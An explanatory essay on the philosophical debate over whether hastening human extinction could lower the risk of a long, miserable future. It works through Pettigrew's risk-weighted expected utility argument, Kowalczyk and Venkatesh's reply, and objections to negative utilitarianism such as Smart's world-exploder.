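# Would hastening human extinction make a long, miserable future more likely?

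## What is the claim about hastened extinction and a miserable future?

Human extinction is the death of every human being, leaving no descendants. Philosophers who write about it mostly ask how bad it would be and how much effort people should put into preventing it. But humanity might also last for an immense time in conditions so terrible that dying out would have been better. A few philosophers have asked whether fear of such a future gives anyone a reason to hasten extinction, which means acting so that it comes sooner or becomes more likely.

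The current exchange began with a working paper by Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, titled *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022). By August of that year Pettigrew had a new version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). Pettigrew's target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives people will lead in it. Pettigrew argues that someone who shares the longtermists' view of what is good, but gives the worst outcomes more weight than their probability alone warrants, may have to favour extinction over survival, because survival makes the worst outcome possible. Pettigrew does not endorse that result. Many readers will take it as a sign that something is wrong with the longtermists' ethics, and Pettigrew stays agnostic about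 whether those readers are right.

*The Monist* published the final version in 2024. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply by two philosophers in London, Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh (2024), appeared directly after it in the same issue. Most of the reply concerns whose attitudes to risk should count when a choice affects other people. In the third section, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh set that dispute aside. They do not think a person should work towards human extinction, even if that person has good reason to be very averse to risk.

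### Four possible futures

Pettigrew divides the possible futures into four kinds. In the long happy future, humanity survives for a billion years, with about ten billion people alive at any time, and nearly all of them live lives of extraordinary pleasure and fulfilment. The long miserable future has the same length and population, but nearly everyone lives in unremitting pain, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. A catch-all category between these two includes long futures of mixed quality and shorter, happier ones. In the fourth kind, humanity dies out within a century.

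A long miserable future is any future that lasts a very long time and contains so much suffering that it is worse than extinction. Pettigrew uses the billion years and the oligarchy as an illustration, and the argument does not depend on either.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh arrange the four futures in two columns:

| Humanity goes on | Humanity soon dies out |
|---|---|
| Long happy | |
| Middling | Extinction |
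| Long miserable | |

The probabilities of the four futures add up to one, so extinction can become more likely only if some future in the left-hand column becomes less likely. Hastening extinction moves probability from left to right, and preventing it does the reverse. Probability can also move up the left-hand column, from misery towards the better futures. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this is the more promising aim, even for someone whose overriding concern is to avoid the worst.

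The case for hastening extinction depends on where the added probability comes from. Pettigrew imagines a charity, the Quiet End Foundation, that works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. A donation makes extinction slightly more likely, and Pettigrew assumes that the other three futures lose probability in proportion to how likely each of them already was. On that assumption the long miserable future has to become less likely. But an attempt to hasten extinction might also change what happens if people survive it. Some invented figures show the difference:

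| Future | No attempt | Quiet end | Damaging attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| Middling | 60% | 48% | 46% |
| Long miserable | 10% | 8% | 14% |
| Extinction | 10% | 28% | 28% |

Both kinds of attempt make extinction equally likely. A quiet attempt cuts the risk of a long, miserable future from 10 to 8 per cent, while a damaging one raises it to 14 per cent because, if people survive it, they are in a worse position than before.

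### What Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim

The claim is that voluntary extinction is unlikely, and that the other ways of hastening extinction may also make a long, miserable future more likely.

Voluntary extinction would come closest to Pettigrew's quiet end. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that it could happen, because so many people want children and so many want heterosexual sex. They point out that Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, expects the movement to fail, since every person on Earth would have to comply and there could be no accidents. In a note, they add that many writers also think groups with high fertility would eventually reverse any voluntary decline. They do not rely on this argument, and they cite a 2022 paper by Samuel Arenberg and colleagues that disputes it.

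If people will not die out by choice, anyone who wants extinction soon has to use what Kowalczyk and Venkatesh call "less peaceful and more painful means". They name three: rapidly exploiting fossil fuels in the hope of triggering catastrophic climate change, creating powerful nuclear and biological weapons for a future war between great powers, and speeding up progress towards advanced artificial intelligence that threatens to cause human extinction.

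They explain each route in one clause. Human life would be worse in a warmer world with no fossil fuel reserves left. Wars cause suffering and reduce the scope for the international cooperation needed to improve the world. Advanced artificial intelligence might disempower humanity even if it does not cause extinction.

Some of these clauses support the conclusion better than others. A hotter world with less fuel would be worse, but a long miserable future has to be so bad, for so long, that extinction would be preferable, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not show that a climate catastrophe that fails to cause extinction would lead to one. Their point about war supports the conclusion less directly. They list permanent totalitarianism, factory farming and poverty among the things that could make a long future miserable, and people who have lost the ability to cooperate across borders would presumably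 be worse at preventing these. Disempowerment by machines comes closest to a long miserable future because it might be permanent, though people could lose control of their future without living in agony.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh word their claim cautiously. They write that it "might be impossible" to move probability towards imminent extinction without moving some towards a long miserable future, and they conclude only that it is "not clear" to them that hastening extinction would be an effective way to reduce the risk of such a future. They offer no estimates. In a note, they concede that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the options, but say their point is that those "are not our options".

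A little algebra shows how much depends on the cases in which people survive. Leave aside extinction from other causes, and let *m* be the probability of a long miserable future if nobody tries to hasten extinction. Suppose an attempt would cause extinction with probability *p*, and let *m′* be the probability of a long miserable future if humanity survives the attempt. The overall probability of misery is then (1 − *p*) × *m′*. This is lower than *m* only if

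*m′* < *m* / (1 − *p*).

With Pettigrew's quiet end, a failed attempt leaves the risk of misery unchanged (*m′* equals *m*), so any chance of success reduces the overall risk. A real attempt with one chance in a hundred of causing extinction reduces it only if the risk for survivors afterwards is no more than about one per cent higher, in relative terms, than before. With one chance in ten, the limit is about eleven per cent. So Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not need to show that a failed attempt would probably lead to a long miserable future. If climate change or war has only a remote chance of causing extinction, a small increase in the survivors' chance of a future worse than extinction is enough for the attempt to raise the overall risk. Ordinary hardship, however severe, does not establish such an increase.

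### Catastrophe, extinction and suffering

An attempt at extinction that fails but does great damage causes a global catastrophe, a disaster that does grave harm worldwide but leaves survivors. The US Congress made much the same distinction in December 2022, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. Congress defined an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people worldwide, but the human population kept growing afterwards.

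Catastrophes that cause human extinction differ in kind from other catastrophes, according to the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, asks where the difference lies. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and prematurely, but others will outlive them. Survivors also matter to the argument about misery, because without them or their descendants nobody would live through a long, miserable human future.

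It can be hard to say who counts as a descendant. Mogensen imagines a time when no human bodies remain, but billions of minds run on computers, all derived from scans of humans in the distant past and all with a psychology much like ours. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. Simon Knutsson (2022), a philosopher who writes about suffering, handles such cases by using "extinction" only for a world where there are no more humans and where humans have neither changed into new beings nor been replaced by them. Mogensen observes that the problem is smaller for the near future, because over a short period the end of humanity and the end of *Homo sapiens* are likely to be the same event.

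Human extinction would not necessarily end suffering, because other animals suffer too. A pandemic that killed every human would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals, since pathogens spread less easily between genetically distant species. Mogensen uses this example to distinguish human extinction from the extinction of all sentient life. The table of four futures has only one cell for extinction, so it doesn't distinguish a lifeless planet from one where animals go on suffering. One cell is enough for Pettigrew's basic model because it counts only human pleasure and pain.

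Researchers who care about suffering, whoever the victims are, use the wider term s-risk, short for suffering risk, to mean a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), where they point out that outcomes in which humans go extinct could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain. The Center's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause into side effects of large projects, deliberate harm by agents with great power, and natural processes in which nobody intervenes. The worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, in the Center's assessment.

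An s-risk differs slightly from the risk of a long miserable future. A long miserable future is by definition worse than extinction, but an s-risk need not be. A civilisation might exploit enormous numbers of other minds for its computations and still be wonderful for its human members, perhaps even better on balance than extinction. Machines could also cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk after the last human had died.

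### Value, effect and permission

Much of the confusion about hastening extinction comes from running together three questions.

Whether extinction would be better than some of humanity's possible futures is a question about value, and it is fairly easy to answer yes. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh quote Winston Churchill, who wrote in 1931 of circumstances in which the destruction of the Earth by a wandering star "might be a merciful deliverance". Someone can accept this about the very worst future without believing that humanity's future will probably be bad, or that human extinction would be good all things considered. Mogensen considers the broader question of whether continued survival is desirable, and deliberately leaves aside moral questions that do not depend on how good or bad outcomes are.

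Torres separates going extinct, which is a process, from being extinct, which is a state. Hermann Vetter drew a similar distinction at a 1968 colloquium in Salzburg, in a remark that Knutsson quotes. Vetter said the real evil of extinction through nuclear war would be the terrible suffering of so many people before they died, and that an instant, painless end would be no evil at all. Someone who sees nothing bad in a world without humans can still think that the process of going extinct could be very bad.

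Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's two-part claim answers a question about cause and effect, which is whether hastening extinction would lower the risk of misery. Someone could regard a long, miserable future as the worst possible outcome and still agree with them. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering and extinction together partly because measures that reduce one risk may increase another, a problem that is not limited to extinction.

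Someone could believe that extinction would be preferable and that a particular act would make misery less likely, yet still hold that nobody may kill people to achieve this. In the 2022 paper, Knutsson starts from the view that extinction would be less bad than continued existence and asks what a person who holds that view is permitted to do. The paper defends ordinary acts, such as arguing that public money should go to preventing violence rather than to colonising space, and does not address killing everyone.

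Kowalczyk and Venkatesh warn that realistic attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve violence in the present. But their argument about misery does not depend on any rule against violence, so it is relevant even to a reader who cares only about outcomes.

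## Why might aversion to risk favour extinction over survival?

Pettigrew starts from consequentialism, the view that the best action is the one with the best outcome. Consequentialists have to choose without knowing which outcome an action will have. Longtermists usually pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. But people who agree on which outcomes are good can reasonably differ over how much risk to take in pursuing them.

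### How risk-weighted expected utility works

Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, yet it seems reasonable for her to take the 49 because she minds the chance of seeing nothing. Diminishing pleasure can't explain her choice, since the hundredth species would please her as much as the first.

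The philosopher Lara Buchak set out a rule that permits Sheila's choice, called risk-weighted expected utility, in a 2013 book. To apply it, rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and start with the value of the worst, since you are sure to do at least that well. Then add each improvement on the way up, after multiplying it by *r*(the probability of doing at least that well). For three outcomes with values *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, from worst to best, this gives

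*u*₁ + *r*(chance of at least *u*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(chance of *u*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂).

The function *r* describes a person's attitude to risk. It rises continuously from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) is just *p*, the rule gives the same answers as expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², each uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, so worse outcomes matter more than they do under expected utility. If Sheila had that attitude, she would value an even chance of 100 birds the same as 25 birds for certain.

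Suppose, with invented figures, that human survival has a 20 per cent chance of leading to misery (worth −100), a 30 per cent chance of a middling future (0) and a 50 per cent chance of happiness (+100). Extinction is worth 0 for certain. The expected utility of survival is −20 + 0 + 50 = +30, so survival ranks above extinction.

The risk-weighted calculation starts at −100. Survival has an 80 per cent chance of turning out at least as well as the middling future, an improvement of 100, and a 50 per cent chance of gaining a further 100. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², those improvements count for 64 and 25, so survival is worth −100 + 64 + 25 = −11 and ranks below extinction.

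| Risk function | *r*(0.8) | *r*(0.5) | Value of survival | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* (neutral) | 0.80 | 0.50 | +30 | Survival |
| *p* to the power 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.35 | +7 | Survival |
| *p* to the power 2 | 0.64 | 0.25 | −11 | Extinction |
| *p* to the power 2.6 | 0.56 | 0.17 | −27 | Extinction |

The last row is roughly as cautious as Buchak thinks a reasonable person can be. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports her suggestion that the limit is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, which makes *r*(0.5) one sixth.

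In this example the ranking changes at an exponent of about 1.68. Someone who would trade an even chance of 100 birds for a certain 36, but not for 35, favours survival, while someone who would accept as few as 26 favours extinction. Both are risk-averse, and they agree about every probability and value. Aversion to risk therefore favours extinction only beyond a certain strength, which depends on the probabilities and values in the gamble.

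### Pettigrew's numbers

Pettigrew gives two versions of the argument. One applies only to people who are themselves risk-averse, and it has four premises. The first is that the morally right choice is the one the correct decision theory picks out, given some attitudes of yours and some that morality sets. The second is that the correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility. The third is that in moral choices you should use your own probabilities and attitude to risk, as long as they are reasonable, but measure outcomes by their moral value. The fourth is that if you are moderately risk-averse, you currently do best by giving your money to the Quiet End Foundation, the imaginary charity that works for a painless end to humanity.

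To support the last premise, Pettigrew assigns numbers to the four futures. The unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure.

| Future | Value | Probability without a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99 in 100 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Pettigrew grants longtermists that the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, because they expect the long rise in human well-being to continue. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. An equal donation to a rival charity, the Happy Future Fund, lowers it by the same amount, and the probabilities of the other futures adjust in proportion.

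A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units, while one to the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by about as much. But Pettigrew finds that this ranking reverses for anyone whose risk function is *p* raised to a power greater than 1.5.

At an exponent of 1.5, the weight on the long miserable future rises by half, from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million, while the weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million. The happy future's weight therefore drops from a hundred times the miserable future's to about a fifth of it. Most of this reversal comes from discounting a very unlikely happy future, and little comes from the extra weight on misery. A risk-averse person who thought a long happy future fairly likely would discount it much less.

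Pettigrew tests the result by changing the assumptions. For exponents of 1.5 and above, it holds whatever the prior probability of extinction. It is less secure when the values assigned to the possible futures change. For example, great art and science might make a happy future better without their absence making a miserable one worse. At an exponent of 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation then ranks higher only if such goods multiply the value of the happy future by no more than about 2.5. At 1.6 the limit is about 8. The result also weakens if both charities spend some of their money on improving any future in which humanity survives. At 1.5, a small improvement is then enough to rank the Happy Future Fund higher, while at 1.7 the improvement has to be much larger.

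The probability of misery also matters, and nobody has good evidence of what it is. With Pettigrew's other figures unchanged and an exponent of 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation no longer ranks first if the probability of the long miserable future is below about 1 in 24 million. With an exponent of 2, the threshold is about 1 in 100 million. These are small differences between numbers that Pettigrew chose for illustration.

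The proportional changes improved on the January 2022 version, in which Pettigrew had the Quiet End Foundation take the same amount of probability from each future where humanity survives. Because the miserable future started out so unlikely, this removed a fifth of its probability but only one part in 5,000 of the happy future's. The later model is much fairer to longtermists, and the conclusion still holds.

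In the version that *The Monist* published, Pettigrew admits that the conclusions seem wrong, but cannot find the step where the argument fails.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

The other version of the argument applies to everyone, including people who enjoy taking risks. It replaces your own attitude to risk with the combined attitudes of the people your choice will affect. Pettigrew supports this with a story about eight hikers roped together on a snowy mountain. The leader reaches a dangerous stretch where, if she falls, she will pull the others down and badly injure them. She can't consult them, but she knows that they all want equally to reach the summit, fear injury equally and agree about the odds. Five would go on and three, who are more risk-averse, would turn back.

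Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, although most of the group would not. If so, someone who chooses for others and might harm them should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Experiments suggest that most people are risk-averse, and Pettigrew expects this to remain true. The combined attitude to risk might then be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation, whoever is choosing. The published article instead uses the story of an organiser of an indoor event during the COVID-19 pandemic, who has to choose between better food and better air filters.

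Buchak had already proposed a stricter rule for choosing on behalf of one other person, which is to use that person's attitude to risk if you know it and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She applies this thinking to climate policy in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, where she argues for giving the worse possible consequences more weight while still giving some to the better ones. Pettigrew thinks the rule for unknown attitudes goes too far, because a one-in-a-million chance that your friend would refuse a gamble would forbid you from taking it for her. Pettigrew also thinks it can be acceptable for a government to build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think the danger outweighs the benefit. So Pettigrew's rule gives cautious people extra weight but not a veto, and applies only to choices that might harm someone.

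To illustrate how to combine people's attitudes to risk, Pettigrew suggests a weighted average of their risk functions, with larger weights for more cautious people. This particular method weakens the argument. Risk-weighted expected utility is linear in *r*, so the average gives each option the weighted average of the values that individuals would give it. On Pettigrew's figures, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation loses about a billion units of value for a risk-neutral person but gains only about 18 million for someone whose risk function is *p*². If risk-neutral people had even 2 per cent of the total weight, the group would favour the Happy Future Fund.

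If the group averaged its exponents instead, a population split equally between risk-neutral people and people with *p*² would have an exponent of 1.5 and favour the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew leaves the method open, but the conclusion depends on it, so the fact that most people are risk-averse doesn't settle what they favour as a group.

### Ann and Bob

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count, except when someone acts as an elected representative or a legal proxy. They think a duty not to expose people to serious risks of harm without their consent explains the hiker case more naturally. This duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is, whereas Pettigrew's rule seems to forbid the operation.

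They don't claim that there is such a duty. If there were, it might not help the case for survival much, because nobody in a long, miserable future will have consented to it. But it would count heavily against violent ways of hastening extinction, since people alive today haven't consented to those either.

Their main objection takes the form of a dilemma. Either a person's attitude to risk reflects what is in that person's interest or it doesn't. If it is only a personal judgment about how to pursue one's goals, a stranger who wants to help has little reason to adopt it. If it does reflect the person's interest, it leads to trouble in a case that involves two people, Ann and Bob. A policy-maker has to choose between two policies:

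| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | Small benefit | Small benefit | Small benefit |
| First policy: Bob | Large benefit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second policy: Ann | Large benefit | Nothing | Small benefit |
| Second policy: Bob | Small benefit | Small benefit | Nothing |

Suppose that a small benefit is worth 1, a large one is worth 10, and Ann and Bob both have the risk function *p*². The first policy gives Ann 1 for certain, while the second is worth about 0.98 to her. The first gives Bob a 1 per cent chance of the large benefit, which is worth 0.001 to him, while the second gives him a 2 per cent chance of the small one, which is worth 0.0004. Bob has a high risk of getting nothing under either policy, so he prefers the one with the better prize. Both of them therefore prefer the first policy.

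Yet in every column the two policies produce the same benefits. In the first column, one person gets a large benefit and the other a small one under either policy, and the policies differ only in who gets which. An impartial policy-maker shouldn't care about that difference, and so should find the policies equally good. If the first policy also made a third person worse off, it would be hard to justify that to them.

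Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk probably don't reflect people's interests, at least if risk-weighted expected utility is a correct account of rational preference. They accept that someone could avoid this conclusion by saying that impartiality concerns only each person's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, not the pattern of benefits afterwards. On that view, the first policy could really be better.

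In 2022, Pettigrew considered a related problem in which, too, a choice that maximises total welfare goes against what everyone affected wants. Pettigrew replied that any plausible decision theory would have this result if it valued outcomes by total welfare, and blamed the result on differences in people's attitudes to risk. The reply has some force, because ordinary expected utility can also override a unanimous preference. But the explanation doesn't fit Ann and Bob, who have the same attitude to risk.

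Mogensen uses a case with the same structure to make a different objection. If we consult people's attitudes to risk out of respect for them, it is odd to then ignore what they all prefer. Respect seems to require working out how good each gamble is for each person, by that person's own standards, before combining the results. Pettigrew instead combines people's welfare first and applies the group's attitude to risk afterwards. The order makes no difference when everyone is risk-neutral and agrees about the probabilities, but for Ann and Bob it determines whether there is any reason to prefer the first policy.

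Pettigrew answered an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper in a blog post, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). Utilitarians value outcomes by total welfare, but their theory doesn't specify an attitude to risk. According to Pettigrew, only the choice of that attitude has to be justifiable to the people affected. If they object that they all wanted something else, the utilitarian can reply that each of them was thinking about their own welfare, while the utilitarian was thinking about the total.

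Mogensen remains unconvinced. Someone who thinks that only good outcomes matter has no reason to fill a gap in the theory with the attitudes of the people affected rather than any other reasonable attitude. Such a reason has to come from a further ideal of respect, and Mogensen finds it implausible that any attractive ideal would let the policy-maker ignore what both people want. This is a problem for an argument aimed at utilitarian longtermists, because they could accept risk-weighted expected utility and still see no reason to adopt other people's caution.

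### When the choice decides who will exist

Attempts to hasten or prevent extinction also change who will live. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show how this causes trouble with two stories about parenthood.

In one example, you can have a child in your turbulent twenties or a different child in your settled thirties. The earlier child has an even chance of a very happy life or a very unhappy one, and will grow up longing for stability and therefore risk-averse. The later child will certainly have a satisfied life, and will grow up to despise stability and love risk. Suppose you should choose according to the attitude to risk of whichever child will exist. Then either choice is wrong once you make it, because the earlier child's caution favours the later child's safe life, and the later child's love of risk favours the earlier child's gamble.

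The other story is a counterexample to a natural repair, which is to judge each option by the attitudes that people would have if you took it. Your child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life wherever you live, but will grow up risk-averse in a quiet suburb and risk-seeking in the city centre. Life in the suburb is slightly better either way, with possible lives worth +11 and −9, compared with +10 and −10 in the city. If the suburban child has the function *p*², they would rate the suburban gamble at −4. If the city child's function is the square root of *p*, they would rate the city gamble at about +4. The repaired rule therefore favours moving to the city, even though your child's life would be a little worse there whether it turned out happy or unhappy.

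Pettigrew anticipated part of the difficulty and suggested that we should reject a gamble if every population that might exist would reject it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that this condition is unlikely to hold, and that the puzzles return if the possible populations are all risk-averse but to different degrees.

The condition may be hardest to meet in the long happy future. In the January 2022 version, Pettigrew considers whether caution evolved in response to scarcity and might fade over a billion comfortable years. Even if it faded, Pettigrew thinks the people in the miserable future would deserve extra weight because they suffer from the gamble. This idea is appealing, but it gives them weight because of how badly off they will be, and a person could accept it without considering anyone's attitude to risk.

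Mogensen finds a deeper problem with the approach that respect seemed to require. To work out how good a gamble is for a person, we need to know how well off that person would be in every possible outcome. But someone who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so we can't do this for anyone who might never exist, which includes nearly everyone in the distant future. If we count only people who are certain to exist, attitudes to risk hardly matter to the question of extinction.

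One could instead assess each possible population separately and then treat the choice between populations as a gamble. Mogensen shows that this method can give absurd results. In one example, a gamble with three equally likely outcomes scores 6.67. Adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome, without affecting anyone else, lowers the score to 4.56. Two of the outcomes then have the same population, so the method merges them and penalises the uncertainty between them before it penalises the gamble as a whole.

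### Cautious people and their own choices

None of this affects the version of the argument that uses only your own attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that someone might reasonably be very cautious about the long-term future without taking that caution from anyone else. To resist this version of Pettigrew's argument, one has to reject risk-weighted expected utility, change the figures, or deny that a real attempt would work like the Quiet End Foundation.

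One objection to the rule itself is that a series of cautious choices can leave someone worse off than a series of gambles would. Pettigrew imagines that Sheila has to plan a trip for Thursday as well as Wednesday. On each day she can take a certain 49 species or gamble on 100, but the Thursday gamble succeeds exactly when the Wednesday one fails. She sees 98 species if she plays safe twice, but is certain to see 100 if she gambles twice. Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about both choices in advance, she will take the first gamble because she foresees taking the second. If she doesn't know, her mistake is no worse than those that people who maximise expected utility make when their beliefs change between two bets.

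Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a stranger result. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that all civilisations become dystopias, worth −100 per planet, and a 70 per cent chance that they all become utopias, worth +100. With the risk function *p*², the gamble is worth −2 on a single planet, so a cautious person would rather have no civilisation there. Humanity can die out now, or wait to see whether it can reach a second planet and prevent civilisation from arising there too. The chance of reaching it is one half.

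Dying out now scores better than waiting (−2 against −15.5), even though waiting might remove a second unacceptable gamble. Waiting introduces a new middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this reduces the weight on utopia more than the weight on dystopia. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to give up the rule. The example shows that aversion to risk and concern about suffering can favour different actions, since someone who wanted to prevent suffering would have a reason to wait.

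Aversion to risk can also favour taking more risks over the long term. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, considers a gamble with an even chance of losing one unit of well-being or gaining two. A cautious planner who uses the risk function *p*² would value it at −0.25 and refuse it. But a hundred independent gambles like this have an expected gain of 50 units and only a 0.04 per cent chance of an overall loss. A planner who looks far ahead and treats many future risks as one bundle should therefore accept more of them. This argument works well for policies that a society can abandon if they do harm, but less well for human survival, because a single bad turn could last for a billion years and there would be no series of independent attempts to make up for it.

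Buchak drew a very different conclusion about extinction from the same theory. In a 2019 lecture that Pettigrew describes, she compared ways to spend a fixed sum of money. She argued that morality requires us to spend it on reducing the chance of extinction rather than on improving the health of people alive now, but on their health rather than on raising the chance of a wonderful distant future. Presumably extinction was among the worst outcomes in her comparison, whereas Pettigrew's model includes one that is far worse. A cautious person's view of extinction depends heavily on whether a long miserable future is likely enough, and bad enough, to be the outcome worth guarding against.

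## Do people who think extinction would be good want it brought about?

A person who thinks suffering matters more than happiness can prefer extinction to survival without being averse to risk. Most philosophers and activists who have this preference would welcome the end of humanity only if people chose it by not having children, though a few would accept force. They disagree mainly about whether those who already exist have a claim to go on living, and about what to do with animals, which cannot decide to stop reproducing.

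### Smart's world-exploder

The simplest view of this kind is negative utilitarianism, which holds that only reducing suffering, or frustrated preferences, counts morally. It grew out of remarks by Karl Popper, who wanted to replace the goal of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

R. N. Smart (1958) named the view in *Negative Utilitarianism* and raised the best-known objection to it. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism therefore implies that the ruler has a duty to use it, yet we would surely call the act wicked. An ordinary utilitarian can explain why by pointing to the happiness the victims would have had, but a negative utilitarian can't,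 because the view gives that happiness no weight.

Smart's example does not require that most lives are bad, that the future will be worse than the present, or even that there will be future generations. It would still work if each person suffered only one toothache. By the same reasoning, painlessly murdering one person would benefit the victim.

Popper had put two other principles alongside reducing suffering, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Someone who blew up the world would presumably break both. Smart thought this did not rescue the theory. He argued that we resist even a kindly tyrant because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but destroying the world would leave no one to suffer later.

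According to Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper replied that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the test of right action, but that he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, likewise describes the theory as "extracted" from Popper's remarks in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989). Popper therefore avoids the objection only because he was not a negative utilitarian.

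People who do hold the view hold it in different strengths. Ord distinguishes four, and an invented future with 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering shows how much they differ:

| Form | How suffering compares with happiness | Is this future worse than a painless extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | Yes |
| Lexical | No amount of happiness outweighs any suffering | Yes |
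| Lexical threshold | No amount of happiness outweighs suffering beyond a certain point | Only if this suffering is beyond that point |
| Weak | Suffering counts more, at some rate of exchange | Only if it counts more than five times as much |

Ord wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) replied with a list of philosophers who had. J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian", and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist said they belonged to the negative utilitarian family. But Arrhenius and Bykvist also endorsed Smart's objection to the strict theory. They give suffering extra weight, which doesn't commit them to ending the world.

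### The same objection to ordinary utilitarianism

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made the argument before Smart did, in 1955, against his own theory that some evils are too great for any good to outweigh. Knutsson mentions Hedenius in *The world destruction argument* (2019) but focuses on how later philosophers have used the argument. Many of them present it as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism has an implication at least as bad.

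Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace us with beings who would be better off in total. If we live on, the future will contain, say, 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and if we are replaced, it will contain 300 and 50. A traditional utilitarian subtracts the suffering from the happiness, gets 90 and 250, and concludes that the killing is right. A negative utilitarian would say it is wrong, because it raises suffering from 10 units to 50. Traditional utilitarianism would require the killing even in a paradise without any suffering, if the replacements were slightly happier.

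Utilitarians have several standard replies to cases in which their theory recommends something terrible, and Knutsson finds that each reply is as useful to negative utilitarians as to other utilitarians. One reply is that people do the most good if they train themselves never to consider such acts. Under either theory, though, killing everyone would still be right if it produced the best result. Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice, partly because it is better to compromise with people who have other goals. Knutsson thinks this also holds for both theories, and leaves open which of them is more likely to recommend killing in the real world.

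Knutsson also thinks the replacement case is the worse of the two, because killing to prevent something terrible seems less objectionable than killing to create more happiness. Knutsson's examples are a vet who puts down a badly injured animal and a police officer who shoots a person about to kill others. But the people in Smart's example are not in agony like the animal or a threat like the gunman, and most of them want to live.

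Johan Gustafsson, who has written a paper against negative utilitarianism, is one opponent who accepts the narrower point that the objection gives nobody a reason to prefer one theory to the other. He grants that many of the common objections have counterparts against the classical theory and so have little force in a comparison. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* quotes this concession and argues that his new objections have counterparts too. None of this helps someone who thinks it would be wrong to kill everyone in either case, who has a reason to reject both theories or to add a rule against killing.

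### Three views of extinction

Torres's distinction between going extinct and being extinct helps clarify what people who favour extinction are in favour of. Almost everybody accepts Torres's starting point, that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, would make it good or bad.

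What Torres calls equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. Further-loss views hold that being extinct is also bad, because of everything it would prevent. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

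| View | Everyone freely chooses to have no children | A catastrophe kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths |
| Further-loss | Very bad | Very bad, and the loss of the future may be the worst part |
| Pro-extinctionist | Better than survival | A terrible process, followed by a better state |

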